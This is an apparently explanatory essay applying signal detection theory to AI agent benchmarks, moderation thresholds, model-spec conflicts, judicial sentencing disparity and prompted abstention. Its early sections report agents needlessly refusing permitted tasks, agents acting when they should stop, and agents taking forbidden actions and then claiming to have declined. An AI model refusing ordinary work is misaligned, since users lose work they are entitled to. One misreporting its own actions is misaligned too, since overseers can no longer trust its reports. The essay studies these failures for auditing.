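Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, the threshold c rose by 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41), while d' barely changed. The newer model declined about 46% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 56%, and needlessly declined about 8% of the others, down from 13%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could have caused this, which fits the numbers, but they had no access to the training.

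GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling the two kinds of task apart, and it also leaned further towards acting. It therefore made far fewer needless refusals (about 9% instead of 21%), but also slightly fewer correct ones (66% instead of 71%). If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5.4's c while discriminating better, it would have declined about 78% of the tasks that it should have declined. A developer who looked only at should-decline tasks would have concluded that GPT-5.5 had become worse at judging when to stop.

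The newest models in these results are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors, so the figures don't describe today's best agents. An auditor could run the same comparison on current agents and generate new tasks with Liu and colleagues' software, in case the published tasks have entered training data.

Liu and colleagues also added a strict instruction to three models' system prompts, telling them to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't:

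| Model | c | d' | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 → 0.24 | 1.49 → 1.90 | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 → 0.40 | 1.32 → 1.80 | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 → −0.65 | 1.73 → 1.77 | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had acted too readily and harmed the one that was already balanced. It also improved discrimination in the first two, but its wording drew on the benchmark's list of reasons to stop, so some of that gain may come from hints. A milder sentence that only permitted the model to ask or decline moved c in the same direction in all three models but raised DeepSeek's d' only from 1.32 to 1.35.

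### Acting first and declining afterwards

An agent can act when it should hold back and still end with a refusal. For example, it might cancel a flight, notice that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, and then tell the user that it can't complete the request. A grader who reads only the final message will wrongly conclude that the agent held back.

Liu and colleagues therefore combine two checks. A program searches the record of tool calls for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, and an AI judge reads the final message. On tasks where the agent could change something, both checks have to agree. Across all should-decline tasks, the agents acted and then claimed to have declined in 115 runs (2.6%). GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the should-decline tasks where it could change something.

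The published d' and c don't have this protection, because Liu and colleagues calculated them from the judge's verdict alone. GPT-5.1's values imply that it declined 66% of the tasks it should have declined, but it passed only 61% of them under the combined check. Late refusals can explain most of that gap. An auditor who wants a threshold for actions should calculate c from the tool record and report the messages separately.

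The opposite mismatch was more common. In 17.8% of should-decline runs, the agent took no forbidden action but didn't say anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user gets nothing to act on. Counting it as a success would raise Kimi K2.5's score from 33% of pairs to 58%, so auditors need to state how they counted these runs.

Checking only the outcome can also mislead. When a user asked for a transfer of $5,000,000 from an ordinary personal account, three models read the balance and then ordered the payment, which failed because the account held only $4,825.33. All three had chosen to act, so an audit of the decision should count the attempted call even though no money moved.

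Agents were not noticeably more careful when an action had lasting effects. On should-decline tasks, the judge classified 63% of responses as refusals when the task involved changes and 62% when it asked only for information. An agent that took the consequences of mistakes into account would have a lower threshold for stopping before a deletion or a payment than before writing a summary.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

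A low d' in an agent can mean that it misjudged the evidence or never looked for it. In three of the eight kinds of task, the reason to stop appears only when the agent uses a tool, so Liu and colleagues could identify when each agent first had the chance to notice it. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the reason had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. In 23%, the reason never appeared, usually because the agent didn't look far enough, and in 3% the agent acted too early.

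GPT-5.5 missed the relevant information in only 3% of its runs on these tasks, but in 28% it had the information and went ahead anyway. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 20% and 36%. Better searching would therefore help DeepSeek V3.2 much more than GPT-5.5.

A single run also contains a good deal of random error. Liu and colleagues ran two models on the whole benchmark three times. On the should-decline tasks, GPT-5.5's results differed across the three runs for 16% of tasks, and Kimi K2.5's for 37%, even though Kimi ran at temperature 0. Between any two runs, about 11% of GPT-5.5's results and 25% of Kimi's flipped. Their overall scores moved by only about 3 points, because nearly as many tasks went from pass to fail as from fail to pass. A stable overall score therefore doesn't show that an agent will treat the same request consistently.

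The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the results. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own software to an open alternative, OpenClaw, its pass rate rose from 79% to 92% on the should-decline tasks but fell from 76% to 70% on the should-act tasks. The company serving the model also changed, so the software may not be the whole cause. When they moved Kimi K2.5 from OpenClaw to OpenAI's software, its pass rate on the should-act tasks rose from 64% to 81%. An audit of an agent therefore has to name this software along with the model and the instructions.

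## Choosing between moving the threshold and repairing the rule

Moderator C separates bad posts from harmless ones poorly and leaves too many bad ones up. The platform could lower C's threshold, run C several times on each post, retrain it or rewrite the policy, but each of these remedies corrects a different fault. An auditor can choose between them with four checks, in this order:

| Check | Result that shows a fault | Remedy |
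|---|---|---|
| Ask several careful readers what the policy requires in disputed cases | They disagree, or accept more than one answer | Rewrite the policy |
| Show the decider the same cases again | Many answers change | Average several readings, or send close cases to a person |
| Compare the steady answers with the labels | d' is low although the answers repeat | Change the ordering, by retraining or replacing the decider |
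| Compare c with its best value | d' is good but c is far off | Move the threshold |

The policy comes first because the labels depend on it. The threshold comes last because its best position depends on d', which the other repairs change.

### When the policy is at fault

If one clause requires moderators to assume good intentions and another requires them to remove anything risky, a careful moderator has to choose between the clauses and may choose differently from one post to the next. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that conflicts like this also leave annotators and training algorithms a good deal of discretion when they rank a model's answers.

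Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured the models' disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and found it substantial on more than 70,000 requests.

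Three AI judges then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. All five replies broke the specification on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most, but on only 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five very different replies all break the specification, there may be no reply that satisfies it. Some of the failures did come from a conflict between assuming good intentions and avoiding risk.

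The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because requests that divide models may be harder, and failures of every kind were more common among them. At least one OpenAI model failed on 82% of a sample of high-disagreement requests, compared with 24% of a sample of all requests. Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that every model shares. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present any point of view.

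The judges' disagreements may be more useful to an auditor. OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% of 5,000 replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, so they were about equally strict, yet they disagreed on 23% of the replies. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted a reply that provided one because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected a reply of this kind on the grounds that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification doesn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, so moving either judge's threshold would not resolve the dispute. Zhang and colleagues recommend clarifying definitions, adding examples and addressing difficult cases explicitly. The auditor can then rerun the disputed cases to see whether the judges disagree less.

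### What averaging repeats can repair

If the policy is clear but the answers keep changing, averaging several readings of each post may help. It leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged and shrinks only the fresh error, which makes up a share 1 − r of the variance if r is the repeat correlation within each group. With n readings, the fresh part falls to (1 − r)/n, so

d' after averaging = d' / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

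For C, whose d' is 0.98, the benefit depends almost entirely on r:

| Readings averaged | d' if r = 0.25 | d' if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1.03 |

Taking nine readings instead of one uses nine times the resources. It closes most of the gap with A if r is 0.25, but almost none of it if r is 0.9.

A majority vote on yes-or-no answers works less well than averaging scores. The majority votes to remove exactly when the middle reading is above the threshold, and the middle reading is noisier than the average. When r is 0.25, three votes would raise C's d' to about 1.28, compared with 1.39 for averaging three scores. Voting also makes mistakes more likely on posts that C usually misjudges. If C judges a post correctly 40% of the time, a majority of nine votes will be correct only 27% of the time.

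Running a model repeatedly at temperature 0 gives nearly identical answers, so averaging them achieves little. The auditor can instead vary the wording and the order of the options and average the answers, which cancels quirks specific to one prompt. Averaging over different models cancels the quirks they don't share.

Any divergence that remains needs a different remedy, because methods that mainly move the threshold, such as the steering and distillation tried on agents, won't correct the ordering. The auditor should read the posts on which C's steady answers contradict the labels and look for what they have in common, such as swearing. The platform can then ask C narrower questions, train it on labelled examples of that kind, or replace it, and check the result on new posts.

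### Deriving the best threshold

Once the platform has ordered posts as well as it can, the best threshold depends on how common rule-breaking posts are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of judging whether someone is angry. If overlooking a threat would do serious harm, or angry people are common, it makes sense to treat an ambiguous face as angry.

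Suppose a post has a probability P of breaking the rule, given the moderator's reading. Keeping it has an expected cost of P × cost of a miss, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm. Removal is therefore better when

P / (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The odds on the left equal the odds before anyone read the post, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here p is the share of posts that break the rule, and the likelihood ratio is the height of the rule-breaking curve at that reading divided by the height of the harmless curve. The moderator should remove the post when this ratio exceeds β, where

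ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Since ln β also equals c × d', the best threshold is

c = ln β / d'

Of the posts that A, B and C checked, 20% break the rule. If a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm, β is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 and ln β is −0.69. The best c is therefore about −0.35 for A and B, whose d' is 1.96, and about −0.70 for C, whose d' is 0.98.

Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 8, the total costs for the 1,000 posts are:

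| Moderator | c now | Cost now | Best c | Misses at best c | False alarms at best c | Cost at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 480 | −0.35 | 18 | 213 | 359 |
| B | −0.30 | 360 | −0.35 | 18 | 213 | 359 |
| C | +0.49 | 930 | −0.70 | 23 | 467 | 652 |

B was less accurate than A, at 78% against 87%, but its threshold is almost ideal for these costs. Moving B's c from −0.30 to the best value would hardly reduce its cost, so a rough estimate of the costs is often enough to set the threshold. Lowering C's threshold would help a lot, but C would still cost far more than A or B.

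The value of p has to come from live traffic, not from the test set. If only 1% of live posts break the rule, A's best c is +1.29, even when misses are counted as eight times as bad as false alarms. On a test set where half the posts break the rule, the same formula gives −1.06, which would be far too strict for the live posts.

### Why equal strictness can do harm

At their best thresholds, A would remove 39% of posts and C would remove 64%. If a manager saw this gap as a fault and required C to remove only 39%, C would miss 61 rule-breaking posts instead of 23, and the total loss would rise from 652 to 741.

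The two moderators already apply the same standard. Each removes a post when the chance that it breaks the rule is above one in nine, the point where removing it and leaving it up have equal expected harm. C's readings are less informative, so they bring that chance below one in nine less often. The same reasoning can justify the lower thresholds of the less accurate radiologists. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the signs of c would reverse, and C should be more lenient than A, with a c of +0.70 against +0.35.

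C's best threshold is still unfair to the people who post. C would remove 58% of harmless posts and A only 27%, so whether a harmless post stayed up would depend heavily on which moderator received it. It would be better to give C's posts to A or improve C's ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

If the platform improves C, it must also reset the threshold. If a repair halved the spread of C's readings but left the threshold at the same point on the seriousness scale, C's d' would rise to A's level, but C would remove about 66% of harmless posts, more than before. The old threshold lies below the average harmless post, so more precise readings put more harmless posts above it.

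### Sentencing guidelines and their aftermath

The US Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to make federal judges' sentences more similar across the country, and binding guidelines took effect in November 1987. Judges used a table of 258 boxes, arranged by the offender's record and the seriousness of the offence. Each box gave a narrow range of sentences, with a maximum 25% above the minimum, and judges could depart from it only in limited circumstances.

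*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges who were randomly assigned cases from the same court. The expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences grew longer. The federal sentencing guidelines may not explain the whole drop, since they covered only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, and new mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes arrived at about the same time.

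These figures measure strictness, not coherence. Two judges with the same average would show no disparity, even if one was harsh on fraud and the other on robbery. In *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) also studied judges' overall severity and found that the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. In the 1979 survey of federal judges, most of the disagreement about prison terms came from differences in how judges treated particular cases. Neither study of the guidelines shows whether they reduced those differences.

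In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, and two decisions in 2007, *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, gave judges even more freedom. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, describes a 2010 study of ten Boston judges by the legal scholar Ryan Scott. Scott found an average difference of more than two years between lenient and harsh judges in cases without a mandatory minimum. The judges also differed in strictness in how often they went below the recommended range: some still did so in about 16% of cases, as they had before 2005, while others now did so in as many as 53%. With so few judges, some of Scott's statistical models did not produce significant results, and disparities grew more in Boston than the national average.

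Yang studied 270,334 cases from courthouses across the country that seemed to assign cases at random. The middle column below shows how much longer a sentence was, on average, from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average:

| Period | Extra months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | 4.0 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
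| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 | 3.9 to 5.5 |
| December 2007 to September 2009, after *Kimbrough* and *Gall* | 5.3 | 4.5 to 6.2 |

The published version, Yang (2014), concludes that disparities have doubled since the guidelines became advisory. That is true compared with the first period, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. The final figure is about a third higher than the one for the period just before *Booker*, and the intervals overlap. There is stronger evidence that judges diverged after *Booker* in how often they went below the recommended range. The standard deviation of their rates, excluding reductions that prosecutors requested, rose from 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points between the second period and the last.

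The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) also measures strictness. It found that differences between judges in 30 cities grew more slowly after 2011 but generally persisted, even within one courthouse.

Limiting judges' choices also gave more power to the people who acted before them. As Anderson and colleagues point out, prosecutors choose the charges, and undercover agents can influence the quantity of drugs that determines the sentence. Yang found signs that prosecutors' decisions to charge a mandatory minimum depended partly on which judge had the case. A platform that forces its moderators to remove posts at the same rate should check whether the people who sort and route the posts have started, in effect, to decide which ones are removed.

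### Telling a model where its threshold is

The simplest way to move a model's threshold would be to state the new one in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with a scoring rule for factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t points. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above t, and raising t should make it abstain more.

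Moon tested 12 versions of small open models from three stages of training in four model families. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

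With the extra line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for an increase. But four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions increased their abstentions by at most 3.4 points. Without the extra line, models treated an average of 13.5% of questions inconsistently, for example by abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. This is incoherence as well as a failure to move the threshold, unless the stated threshold changed the models' confidence.

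The models' ignorance of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain the result. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. All the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. In earlier work that Moon describes, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

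People also tend to move their thresholds too little. In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone paid four times as much as recognising a low one. With a sensitivity (d') of 3.5, the best threshold (c) was −0.40, but healthy volunteers averaged −0.13 and people with anxiety or low mood averaged +0.05.

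System prompts can change how often models refuse, so an instruction may move a threshold in the right direction, but it is a poor way to set an exact value. It is more reliable to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold outside it. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. Moon then took the probability the model gave to the "correct" option and adjusted it using labelled questions to estimate the chance that the answer was right. With this estimate, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

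An outside cut-off still needs enough suitable labels. When Moon fitted the probability adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another with more obscure topics, the models answered too often at 0.75 and scored worse than if they had always abstained. For one model, the method scored worse than always abstaining when it used 100 labelled questions, but better when it used 200. A platform that uses this method for moderation should therefore take its labelled posts from live traffic and update them when the traffic changes.
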